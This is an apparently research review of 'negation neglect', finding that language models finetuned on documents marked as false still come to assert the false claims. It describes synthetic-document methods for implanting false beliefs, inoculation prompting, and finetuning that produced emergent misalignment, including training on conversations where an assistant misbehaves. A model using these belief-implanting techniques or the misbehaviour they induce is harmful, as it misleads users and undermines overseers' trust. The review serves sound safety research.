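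d′ = √2 × z(AUC).

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and *z* converts this chance into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the scores carry no information about truth (an AUC of 50%), and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 76%. A negative d′ means the false statements tend to score higher. With 748 pairs, the method can return a d′ of at most 4.54.

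| Model | d′ of answers, base version | d′ of answers, after all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, supervised finetuning alone corrected the answers. Probes trained on the negated statements themselves reached 4.54 in all four base models.

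The answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus may instead have followed the association between city and country, as the probe fitted on simple statements did. That probe's d′ was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, which means that a true negated statement outscored a false one only about 18% and 16% of the time, respectively. After supervised finetuning, the same kind of probe scored true negated statements higher on average than false ones in both models (d′ of 0.69 and 3.05). The study did not check whether the base models' answers matched the probe's scores statement by statement, so the link is plausible but unproven.

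To find where finetuning had produced the improvement, the study copied activations from the finetuned version of each model into the base version. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activations at the words of the statement transferred 82% of the improvement, so finetuning had changed how the model represents a negated sentence. In Apertus, the same operation never transferred more than 23%, and most of the change was at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. OLMo 2's answers may have improved because its finetuning mixture of about 939,000 conversations included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true. As with Kassner and Schütze's BERT, practice at judging truth may have taught the model to use what it already represented.

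### "Not", "un-" and "no longer"

All these tests use an explicit "not" or a close equivalent, but writers have many other ways to deny something. A fact-checker can write that a story is untrue, that an event never happened, or that a politician no longer holds an office. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) sorts such expressions into affixal cues ("unable", "careless"), single words ("not", "without") and multi-word cues ("no longer", "rather than").

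One study tested four small models on questions about passages containing negation cues. Llama 3.2 3B answered 56% correctly when the cue was an affix, 61% when it was a single word and 68% when it was a longer phrase. RoBERTa-large scored 51%, 57% and 53% on the same three types. For BERT-large and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the differences were small and the order of the cue types was not the same. Affixes seem somewhat harder for some models, but not all.

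Tan and Blanco then gave the models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. Training on affixal cues helped most on this test. It raised RoBERTa-large from 54% to 68%, but Llama 3.2 3B gained less than one point, which could be chance. The advantage remained when they used six cues of each type with equal numbers of examples, so it did not come only from the greater variety of affixal cues.

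The form of a negation also affects larger models. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short logic problems, such as whether Savir might be at a party if he will probably be there. They negated the questions in several ways, including "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". The wording changed a model's accuracy by up to 64 percentage points, although the logic was the same.

Some of this gap may come from how English phrases negative questions. "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" sounds as if the speaker expects a yes, but under the literal reading used for scoring, the correct answer is no. Hasan and colleagues discuss this problem. Many models also had a general preference for "Yes" or "No". When the researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions with "Yes" and "No" answers and used the lower score, only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

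### From reading to training

Poor reading of "not" could still contribute to what a model learns from denials, if training on "Bokaro is not in India" strengthens the link between Bokaro and India. The risk is probably greatest in small models and early in pretraining, when OLMo 2 did worst on negated prompts. The repair in Apertus might not help much, because it acts where the model prepares an answer, and ordinary training documents don't end with a question about whether their sentences are true.

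But reading failures are unlikely to be the main reason finetuned models assert claims from documents labelled false, because models mostly reject those claims when they read the same documents in a prompt. The two failures also involve different forms of denial. The models in this section had trouble with a "not" inside the sentence, which Mayne and colleagues' models mostly learned correctly. Mayne and colleagues' models instead failed to learn from separate warnings, which they could read.

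The direction of the errors doesn't fit either. Shortcut heads and weak suppression pull a model back towards associations it already has, such as Madrid with Spain. Before finetuning, no model associated Ed Sheeran with winning an Olympic final, so such a shortcut would favour Noah Lyles. It could favour Sheeran only after training had created that association, and it might then make the association harder for a later denial to remove.

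Finetuning the base versions of Apertus and Qwen3 on the same documents, some with labels and some with local negations, would be a direct test. Apertus misjudges negated statements and Qwen3 doesn't, so if the ability to read negation matters much, Apertus should learn more of the denied claims as true. If both models learn the denials correctly but still learn the labelled claims as true, the cause must lie in the training.

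## Training on documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether synthetic document finetuning would keep working on future models, which might recognise the documents as fakes and ignore them. In an appendix to their study, they gave the model increasingly clear signs that the documents were false, and found that such labels matter little in training.

The researchers first tried teaching models about the technique itself. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, then finetuned it on the false documents. In a second version, they put the blog post in the system prompt of models they had already finetuned. Neither version lowered belief in the false claims.

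### Warnings and pretence

Next, they put a notice at the top of every document. In the short version, they described the text as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In the longer version, they also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims, those that contradict basic science or history, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more eye-catching notice, which attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

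When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it identified the disclaimer and classified them as false. Before finetuning, Llama 3.3 70B also rated documents without a disclaimer as highly synthetic on most subjects, often nearly as synthetic as those with one. Finetuning on the documents without a disclaimer still changed its answers. The finetuned models rated documents on the subject they were trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and they rated documents about some of the plausible claims as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

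Only one approach prevented the model from adopting the claims. The researchers finetuned it on synthetic chats in which an assistant answers questions as if a claim were true. Each chat began with a system prompt that set out the false story, labelled it as false, and told the model to pretend during the conversation that it was true. When tested without the prompt, the model did not assert the claims.

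| Text added to the training examples | Format | Belief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice that the text is false | Documents | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Notice with a summary of what is false | Documents | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Notice in the user's question or the assistant's answer | Chats | Lower for egregious claims only |
| False story with an instruction to pretend it is true | Documents | None for egregious claims; for the rest, clearly lower on one test |
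| False story with an instruction to pretend it is true | Chats | None for any type of claim |

In the "one test" in the fourth row, the model reads a true and a false account of the subject and chooses the more likely one. The chat format can't fully explain the last row, because warnings in chats mostly failed.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, so that training changes the role without changing the model's ordinary truthful behaviour. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure it. Research on a related method offers an explanation that is easier to test.

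The method is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the very trait they don't want the model to learn. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the instruction for the test. This time the model answered in English, and often still in capitals. Their explanation has three steps:

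1. A model that normally answers in English gives a Spanish answer a low probability, so training on one makes large changes to the weights.
2. With the instruction in front of it, the model already expects Spanish, and the answer is much less surprising.
3. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to change how it behaves when the instruction is absent.

Several results support this account. Finetuning a model on insecure code tends to make it misbehave in unrelated conversations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this with a training prompt that described the model as malicious, or one that described its code as often having subtle errors. A prompt worded much like the second one, but which left out the errors, did not help, and neither did a meaningless trigger word. In another experiment, they invented an association, such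 as one between the name Alice and writing in capitals, and found that a prompt relying on it worked only after they had taught it to the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate study with the same main title, found that the prompts that best prevented a behaviour were those that produced it most strongly before finetuning.

These studies are about habits, not factual claims, but the same reasoning applies to the pretence test. A model told to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F will give that temperature before any training, so it learns little from the training chats. A brief warning that a document is false doesn't make the model more likely to give 450°F beforehand, so it can still learn the claim from the document.

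The longer warning is harder to explain this way, because it summarised the false story in advance and still failed. The summary was part of the training text, so the model may have learned the claim by learning to predict the summary. A small experiment that Mayne and colleagues report only informally gives some support to this explanation. They trained a model on whole documents as an assistant's answers and added a paragraph describing the claim to the user's message. They left this paragraph out of the loss, so the model could read it but did not have to learn to predict it. Adding the paragraph in this way prevented all belief in the claim.

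Sutradhar and Roger found something similar when they finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before each document, they added a tagged line that stated its claim as fact, and they also left this line out of the loss. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest, 0.00006, the model learned to assert the claims when the tagged line was present, but its belief in them without the line did not change. At two and four times that rate, the model asserted the claims without the line too.

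Neither of these experiments relied on telling the model to pretend. The results may depend on whether the claim is already in the model's context, in text it isn't trained to predict, when it starts on the document. The instruction to pretend probably also contributes, since in ordinary documents it reduced belief more than the longer warning did. To separate the two effects, researchers could put the same summary in the same place, always exclude it from the loss, and follow it with "this is false" in one version and "pretend this is true" in the other.

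### Six fabricated claims

Slocum and colleagues treated warnings as a side question, and their notices may have been too short or too easy to miss. Mayne and colleagues devoted a whole study to labels. They fabricated five claims besides Sheeran's victory, including that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming and that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They used about 10,000 labelled documents for each claim.

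The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The researchers finetuned a separate copy for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions. Some questions were open-ended, some were fill-in-the-blank, and some were meant to detect whether the model was only repeating the claim.

Before training, the average belief rate was 2.5%. Training on the documents labelled false raised it to 88.6%, and training on the same documents without labels raised it to 92.4%, so the labels removed only about 4% of the increase. Putting labelled documents in the original model's prompt, instead of training on them, gave a belief rate of 15.3%.

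The comparison with the prompt is a little uneven because a prompt can hold only a fraction of 10,000 documents. The 15.3% is also higher than the 2.5% before training, so even with the warning in its prompt, a model is somewhat more likely to agree with the claim than a model given no documents.

Adding repeated warnings lengthened the documents to 1,684 tokens on average but left belief rates about as high as before. The effect also appeared in the other models tested, Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It did not depend much on the rank of the LoRA adapters, though the researchers went no higher than rank 64 and did not finetune all of a model's weights. Stating the true version of events reduced the effect, but less than local negation did.

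These results seem to conflict on one point with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, because a pop singer winning an Olympic sprint also sounds egregious. But the claims may differ in how much they contradict. An inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with much of the physics the model has learned, whereas Sheeran's victory conflicts mainly with reports of one race and what the model has learned about him. Mayne and colleagues also changed the way they generated documents, which they found made claims easier to implant. The average could also hide a large effect on one claim. The labels lowered average belief by 3.8 points, so if they affected only one of the six claims, belief in that claim could have fallen by as much as 23 points.

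### Fictional, unreliable or unlikely

Mayne and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents with four kinds of label that don't reject the claim outright. Some called the story fictional, attributed it to an unreliable source, or gave it a low probability, such as 3%. As before, they put the labels at the top and bottom of the documents in one version and around every sentence about the claim in another.

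Training raised the model's belief rate from 12.0% to above 97% with every label and in both versions. The contrast with a careful reader is clearest for the probability label. A reader who trusted that label would give the claim a 3% chance of being true, but the finetuned model asserted it almost every time.

This result counts against explanations that depend on the word "not" or on something peculiar to denials. A statement that a story comes from an unreliable source doesn't negate anything, yet models still failed to learn from it. Models seem to have trouble with any information about a claim that is stated separately from the claim.

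In an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, a user called gabeorosan reports that plainly stating that a document was false had little effect on what models believed. Belief fell significantly when a label of roughly the same length attributed the text to a known writer of fiction or cited a credible expert who called it false. gabeorosan suggests that models learn more from framings that resemble what they saw in pretraining. This is weak evidence, since the summary of the experiments gives no belief rates, and it seems to conflict with the failure of Mayne and colleagues' fiction label. Both results could hold if a familiar author's name gives the model something to connect the story with and the word "fictional" doesn't.

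### Behaviour labelled as forbidden

Developers also use synthetic documents to teach models values, and the documents may include examples of what a model should not do. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a label makes these examples safe. They generated conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, each preceded by a warning that the model should not produce such responses. They then trained models on the warnings and conversations together as plain documents, not in the format the models use for real conversations.

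The models answered three sets of questions. One covered the types of misbehaviour in the training data, another came from earlier research on emergent misalignment, and the third covered everyday safety, where bad advice would be dangerous. After training on conversations with warnings, Qwen3-30B-A3B, another small open model, gave misaligned answers about as often as it did after training on the same conversations without them. The effect seemed strongest on questions similar to the training data.

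Not all the models behaved this way, so the finding is weaker than the one about factual claims, which held for every model tested. It shows that a model can learn behaviour that a label forbids, but gives little idea of how often this would happen.

This result also contrasts with inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues trained a model with a prompt telling it that it was "a malicious, evil assistant", and it misbehaved much less afterwards than a model trained without the prompt. Mayne and colleagues warned a model not to behave badly, and the warning gave little protection. This is roughly what we would expect if surprise drives the learning. Telling a model that it is evil makes bad answers less surprising, so it learns little from them. The warning doesn't have the same effect, and might even make them more surprising.

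However, the two experiments are too different for a firm conclusion. One used chats and a large commercial model, and the other used plain documents and a small one. Tan and colleagues also found that certain system prompts they had not used in training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misbehaviour in their inoculated models. The models had apparently learned the behaviour under a condition wider than the original prompt.

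### Holding a model to denial

A label could fail for two reasons. A model may be unable to predict the labelled documents well unless it treats the claim as true. Or it may be able to predict them just as well while denying the claim to users, but training doesn't produce that behaviour. Mayne and colleagues designed a two-phase experiment to distinguish these explanations, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim about Vesuvius.

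1. They took 150 open-ended questions about the claim and had the original model answer each one ten times. It knew nothing of an eruption in 2015, so its answers either denied the claim or did not mention it.
2. In the first phase, they finetuned the model on the documents with repeated reminders and on these answers at the same time. The answers acted as a constraint that pulled the model back towards its original behaviour in chats.
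3. They measured the loss on labelled documents that the model had not trained on. It fell from 2.00 to 1.12. Finetuning without the constraint also brought it down to 1.12.
4. In the second phase, they took the answers away and continued training on the documents alone. The belief rate rose quickly.

The first phase shows that a model has enough capacity to deny the claim in chats and still predict the documents well, and that training can produce both behaviours. But once nothing reinforced the denial, the model went back to asserting the claim. In the second phase, belief rose most for the most plausible claims, which were also the ones for which labels had failed most completely.

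Mayne and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true. They do not establish where the bias comes from, and there are at least three possible reasons why the model abandons a solution that seems to work equally well.

First, the two solutions may not predict the documents equally well. Two losses that both round to 1.12 can differ by almost 0.01. If these are averages per token in nats, as is usual, the difference could be nearly 17 nats over a document of 1,684 tokens. A model that treats the claim as true might be slightly but consistently better at predicting details of the eruption. This advantage would be too small to show in the rounded average, but training would still favor that solution. In that case the bias would come partly from the documents.

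Alternatively, the advantage could be zero, and the model could drift because training is noisy. Each step uses a small batch of documents, so the weights keep moving a little even after the loss stops falling. If many more of the weight settings that fit the documents make the model assert the claim in chats than deny it, this random movement will tend to end at a setting where the model asserts it. This is closer to what people usually mean by a bias towards simple solutions.

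The third possibility is that the constrained model never represented the claim as false. It might have learned the claim from the documents and, separately, learned from the 150 questions to deny it in chats. In the second phase, the model would then just be forgetting to deny the claim, as models often forget things when developers stop training on them. Researchers could check this by training on unrelated text instead of the documents in the second phase. If the denials faded just as fast, the documents would not be causing the change. Linear probes on the model after the first phase might also help, though such probes have limits.

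Slocum and colleagues normally start each synthetic document with an artificial tag, which they exclude from the loss, and mix in ordinary web pages without the tag. This makes the finetuned model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but it hardly affects whether the model treats the claim as true when asked. The result makes the bias more puzzling, because the model does use what comes before a document to learn when to mention the claim, yet it still learns the claim itself unconditionally.

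A plausible reason is that training on the web pages penalizes the model for mentioning the subject everywhere, but, as in the label experiments, nothing in the training text penalizes it for asserting the claim. The 150 questions did penalize that while they were part of the training.

One member of Mayne's team has suggested that unfamiliarity may also contribute. Few pretraining documents present a detailed story between paragraphs that reject it, so models may never have learned how to interpret such documents. If so, training on more of them should help. The team tested this on a small scale by training on labelled documents about many claims, together with documents that consistently described those claims as false. The results were mixed or negative, though a larger attempt could turn out differently.

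### An outside test

Most of the evidence about labels comes from a single group, but Penman got the same result when running a baseline for a new training method. Penman used different training code and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than those in Mayne and colleagues' main experiments. The documents for two claims, one about Sheeran and one about an invented dentist in Portland, came from Mayne and colleagues. Penman wrote the rest, which were about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, each from a different field.

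The results give the share of answers that coherently treat the claim as false, so here a higher number is better. An answer that only builds on the claim, for example by making up opening hours for the dentist's practice, still counts as absorbing it.

| Claim | Training text | Share rejecting the claim, no labels | Share rejecting the claim, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran won the 100 metres | About 10,000 documents | 0.22 | 0.22 |
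| The dentist in Portland | About 10,000 documents | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 24 invented novelists | One paragraph and five paraphrases each | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 other invented subjects | One paragraph and five paraphrases each | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Models trained on labelled text rejected the claim about 9% of the time, averaged over the four rows. In the two long runs, belief grew gradually as the model trained on more documents, and the labels slowed this only slightly.

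The dentist row suggests that labels did not help. It is only weak evidence that they made things worse, because the figure without labels is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.30 ± 0.20). Penman asked only five questions about each of these two claims, at 13 points near the end of training. Those points were five training steps apart, so the answers are not independent.

The invented subjects, including the novelists, are a cleaner test of labels than Sheeran is, because the model's earlier training contained nothing about them that could contradict the story. The labels seem to have had a small effect in the fourth row, since 0.07 and 0.12 each have a margin of only 0.02, but the model still rejected the claim in only about one answer in eight.

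These rows also show that a model can neglect a label without training on thousands of documents. Each novelist had six short texts, and training lasted 20 steps. However, Penman used a high learning rate for the novelists, 0.0005, which is ten times the rate for Sheeran and the dentist. Sutradhar and Roger's claims escaped from their frame at higher learning rates, so the learning rate may explain some of the failure with the novelists. The labels also made no difference for Sheeran, but the learning rate is less likely to explain that result. The Sheeran run used the same base model as Sutradhar and Roger, and a slightly lower learning rate than the one at which their frame held.

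## Debunking, corrections and retractions

A debunking text tries to convince readers that a claim in circulation is false. Unlike a labelled document, it treats the claim as false throughout. A full debunking has four parts, as in this invented fact-check of the Sheeran rumour.

| Part | Example | What a model could learn by predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Myth restated | A post with two million views says Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres in Paris. | That Sheeran's name goes with the race, and that people are making the claim |
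| Denial | Sheeran did not win the race or run in it. | That the claim is false |
| True account | Noah Lyles won the final. | The right answer to the question of who won |
| Explanation of the error | The photo in the post comes from a music video in which Sheeran plays a sprinter. | How the rumour began, in text that makes sense only if the claim is false |

A model in training has to predict all four parts, so it could learn something from each. The most direct way to test which part matters would be to delete one part at a time from real fact-checks and train a model on each version. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who changed the parts in machine-written documents.

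### Adding the true account

The researchers' labelled documents did not include a true account, and models trained on them had an average belief rate of 88.6%. When the researchers added corrections with the true version of events, such as Lyles's victory, the rate was 39.9%, so the models still asserted the false claims in about two out of five answers. Repeating the warnings had made little difference, so the true account reduced belief in a way that more denial did not.

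The calculation with Models A and B suggests a reason. A sentence that names Lyles as the winner penalises a model that has learned to answer "Sheeran" in every context, but a warning that the story is false does not name anyone, so the same model can predict it quite well. The true account also agrees with what the model learned in pretraining, so training on it only has to preserve an existing answer.

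Belief after these corrections was highest for the more plausible claims. This fits the second part of the explanation, because a plausible claim usually conflicts with less of what the model has already learned. But plausible claims are easier to implant in general, so the pattern may have little to do with the corrections.

### Denying the claim in its own sentence

For two of the claims, Mayne and colleagues also trained models on documents with local negations. Belief rates were 0% for one claim and 7% for the other, which was that a man called Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. That claim is very plausible, so the result is not limited to outlandish stories. But two claims are very few, and the result for a third could easily be different.

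It is also unclear why these documents worked. The position of the "not" changed, but so did the rest of the text, because a document that denies Sheeran's victory can't go on to describe his medal ceremony. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on documents of only a sentence or two. "The following is false. Sheeran won the 100 metres" and "Sheeran did not win the 100 metres" are both too short to describe a medal ceremony. If models still learned the claim from the first but not from the second, the position of the denial would matter by itself.

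On the web, a rumour and its debunking usually exist side by side. One of the researchers recalls a test in which half of the documents supported a claim and the other half denied it locally. He gave no exact figures, but remembers the belief rate ending near zero for the more egregious claims. If the result holds, a modest amount of well-written debunking could be enough to keep a model from believing an absurd rumour, but the test would provide little evidence about plausible ones.

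### The invented dentist

The remaining 7% for Holloway came from one kind of question. The model denied that he was a dentist in open-ended answers, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank about his job. If the four types of question had roughly equal weight and the blanks accounted for all of the 7%, the model would have written "dentist" in about 28% of them.

The model seems to have learned an association between Brennan Holloway and dentistry without the assertion that Holloway is a dentist. An association means that one expression makes another more probable, as when Holloway's name makes words about teeth more probable. An assertion is a claim that the model treats as true when it answers questions. A thousand sentences saying that Holloway is not a dentist are evidence against the assertion, but they also put "Holloway" and "dentist" close together, so a model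 can correctly learn from them both that the words are associated and that the claim is false. A fill-in-the-blank test can't distinguish an association from an assertion, because a strong association is enough to produce the word "dentist".

Mayne and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the training but excluding all words related to dentistry from the loss. These words remained in the model's input, but training no longer pushed it to produce them. The belief rate fell to 1.6%. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model learned the denial, because a model that had learned nothing about Holloway would also have a low belief rate. Counting the answers that reject the claim, as Penman did, would settle the question.

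Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, had already shown that training can produce an association without much of a usable fact, even when the text endorses the fact. They finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. One set of texts stated each fact plainly in ten different ways. To check what the models had learned, the researchers calculated a negation ratio:

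p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not").

A model that has learned the fact should give "Copperton" a much higher probability in the first case, so the ratio should be well above 1. After training on the plain statements, the ratio was close to 1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered every simple question about the facts correctly but only 38.8% of questions that required combining two of them, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

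The other set of texts never stated the fact directly. For instance, a passage would say that Copperton is coloured green, two other cities are red and blue, and the capital of Andoria is green. All three cities appear equally often with Andoria, so the model can't predict the text from word pairs alone. The negation ratio was clearly higher after training on these passages, and the same Llama model got 92.5% of the two-step questions right.

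These results suggest that labelled documents may also teach models to associate Sheeran with the race, but association can't fully explain the average of 88.6%. That average covers four equally weighted types of question, so even a model that filled every blank with the false answer would have to average about 85% on the other three. Synthetic documents are also much more varied than ten plain sentences, and Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models generally used their false claims in related tasks. But association may well explain part of a low belief rate, such as the one for Holloway, and studies that report a single average can't rule this out.

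### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the text online under a notice. The journal might say in the notice that the conclusions were misleading, and the page may show the notice a few times. Of the four parts, a retracted paper has the claim at full length and a separate denial, but often no true account, so it is the closest natural match to the labelled documents.

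A retraction doesn't always mean that the claim is false. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or ethical violations, and the findings of those papers may still be sound. A model should learn from most notices that the paper no longer supports the claim. Learning to deny every retracted claim would also be a mistake.

Mayne and colleagues ran some rough early trials on retracted papers. In some cases, a model gave a paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, even though it identified the paper as retracted when asked about it by name. Negation neglect would look like this outside the laboratory, but the researchers didn't pursue it because there were too many other explanations. The training text may contain copies of the paper from before the retraction, as well as news stories about the findings or the retraction.

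Published studies have tested each half of this pattern separately. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online, most of them retracted. They asked it to rate the research quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average score was between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

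They then extracted 61 claims from retracted papers, excluding papers retracted only for duplication or ethics, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive, counting those that called the claim partly true or consistent with research. Only 1.1% called a claim false. The model affirmed, for example, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of the species turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. For nearly all the papers, the problems had become public before the model's training data ended.

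The model doubted five claims every time, three of them about COVID-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model had either been trained on a lot of text about these topics or received special safeguards for them. The first explanation would fit the results on local negation, since articles about COVID-19 treatments often negate a claim within the sentence that states it and explain what went wrong. If the second is correct, these answers provide no evidence about how models learn from debunking.

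A retraction notice seems to lower a paper's score when it is in the prompt. For two papers, the researchers accidentally put a retraction notice in the prompt in place of the abstract, and these papers received average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 on a four-point scale. The missing abstracts may partly explain the low scores.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access directly about the retractions, using 161 of the papers, all retracted before October 2023. The models identified 12%, 16% and 18% of them as retracted, and usually gave a reason that was at least partly wrong. They rarely called ordinary papers retracted, doing so in only about 0.1% of their answers about 34,070 such papers. Three papers in this second set had "RETRACTED:" in the title, and with the full text in the prompt, the models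 identified the retraction in eight out of nine cases.

The three models tended to recognise the same papers as retracted. They agreed on 14 of the 161, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced about 0.5 agreements. Recognition therefore probably depends on what the training data contained. Thelwall suggests that models usually either don't retain a retraction or store it in a form that a title and abstract don't retrieve.

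This makes the published evidence weaker support for negation neglect than it first appears. Negation neglect means that a model learned the claim despite being trained on the notice. If the training data never included the notice, or included it once among many copies without it, the model has learned an uncorrected claim. A stronger test would ask the same model whether each paper has been retracted and whether its findings are true. The papers of interest are those the model identifies as retracted but whose findings it still affirms. For a model with public training data, such as Olmo, researchers could then check whether the copies of those papers it was trained on had a notice.

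In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) collected 141 claims from papers that were in an open training collection and that journals retracted after 2024, so the copies in the collection probably had no retraction notice. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave exactly the expected answer to 88% of one set of questions about the claims and 85% of a second set phrased differently. These figures are high partly because the researchers had used the same model to select the questions. They show that a model can retain retracted claims, but they don't measure how often this happens.

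The researchers also tried to remove the claims with further training. One method made the expected answers to the first set of questions less likely while preserving answers to other questions. Accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on the first set, but only from 85% to 78% on the second. They conclude that such methods mostly suppress particular phrasings. The results are more mixed than that, since training on the second set reduced accuracy on the first from 88% to 55%. With a Llama model, another method reduced accuracy sharply on both sets, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also dropped from 65% to 51%. Claims can therefore be corrected to some extent after training, though this can also reduce the model's general knowledge.

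Tools that can look up a paper can still fail to mention that it was retracted. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues) tested nine free tools in 2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. Three tools made specifically for research did so for none. The scoring was strict, so an answer that called a paper "heavily criticised" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

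Results also varied by chatbot in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which tested three chatbots with 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's count may be low because it was worse at identifying the papers, rather than because it recognised the retractions, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question. Results like these matter to people who use the tools, but they reflect the combined effects of search, training and product design, so they can't show what a model learned from a retraction notice.

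### Common misconceptions and real fact-checks

The idea that models pick up false claims from human writing predates these experiments. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The larger models of the time were generally less truthful on it than the smaller ones. The researchers attributed this to larger models being better at imitating human text, including its mistakes.

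TruthfulQA can't show which text a mistake came from. Much of the writing on whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis debunks the idea, so a model that repeats the myth may have learned it from believers or from articles that reject it. The trend with model size comes from models that predate modern post-training, and applying it to current assistants would require new evidence. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them.

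Researchers now also use the test to check for side effects. Penman reports that Qwen3-8B scored 0.70 before finetuning, 0.67 after training on false documents without labels, and 0.63 after training on the labelled versions. These scores are weak evidence that the labels made the model less truthful in general, because the last two differ by only four points, Penman gives no margin of error, and finetuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to belief.

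*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finetuned GPT-4o-mini to correct false claims in its prompt, using examples that each corrected a factual error in the first step of reasoning. Before finetuning, false information in a question reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 86%, even though the model had learned the relevant facts. Finetuning raised the frequency of corrections from about 9% to 94%. Learning to make corrections is different from learning facts from them, and it is still an open question what the model would have learned about the world from a collection of real fact-checks.

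### How people respond to corrections

People also go on using a claim after reading that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a standard experiment, participants read a report of a warehouse fire that mentions paint and gas cylinders stored in a cupboard, then a correction saying the cupboard was empty. Many still mention the paint when they explain the thick smoke. The effect is smaller when the correction gives another cause for the fire, similar to the benefit of adding a true account to the training documents.

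The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. Mayne and colleagues read the research as showing that warnings like theirs cancel this effect in people, although one member of the team is unsure whether that lasts. If they are right, the effect is a poor analogy for negation neglect, because the same warnings barely reduced negation neglect in language models.

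A third finding, the backfire effect, looks the most similar, but its standard explanation does not fit these models. Early experiments on political claims reported that a correction could strengthen people's belief in the claim. Later experiments with more people and more claims mostly failed to reproduce this, and corrections usually work at least a little. Where the effect does occur, the standard explanation is that people defend something they already believe. Before training, none of the models had a belief that Sheeran was an Olympic champion.

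*Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation* (Weil, Schul and Mayo, 2019) is the closest comparison to local negation. The researchers compared sentences such as "honey is made by butterflies" with "honey is not made by butterflies". Nearly all participants knew that bees make honey. In the first experiment, 250 people read the sentences and only had to say whether the words were in a grammatical order. The researchers then tested their memory of the false concept ("butterflies") and the valid one ("bees"), though no sentence had mentioned bees.

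Over five experiments, participants generally remembered "bees" less well relative to "butterflies" after the plain false sentence than after the explicit denial. People who notice that a sentence is false don't necessarily think of the truth, and an explicit "not" seems to encourage them to do so. This resembles the models' greater success with local negation. But the plain sentences had no warning, so participants had to rely on their own knowledge to reject them. The study therefore doesn't show whether people learn less from a separate label than from a "not".

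Weil and colleagues also review evidence that negation can backfire when a reader has no alternative to the false concept. A person who reads that honey is not made by butterflies can think of bees instead, but one who reads that Brennan Holloway is not a dentist has no other job to give him, and may remember mainly that he had something to do with dentistry. The model that wrote "dentist" in the blanks had no alternative job for him either. A simple test would be to add to every document that Holloway is a plumber and see whether the model still writes "dentist".

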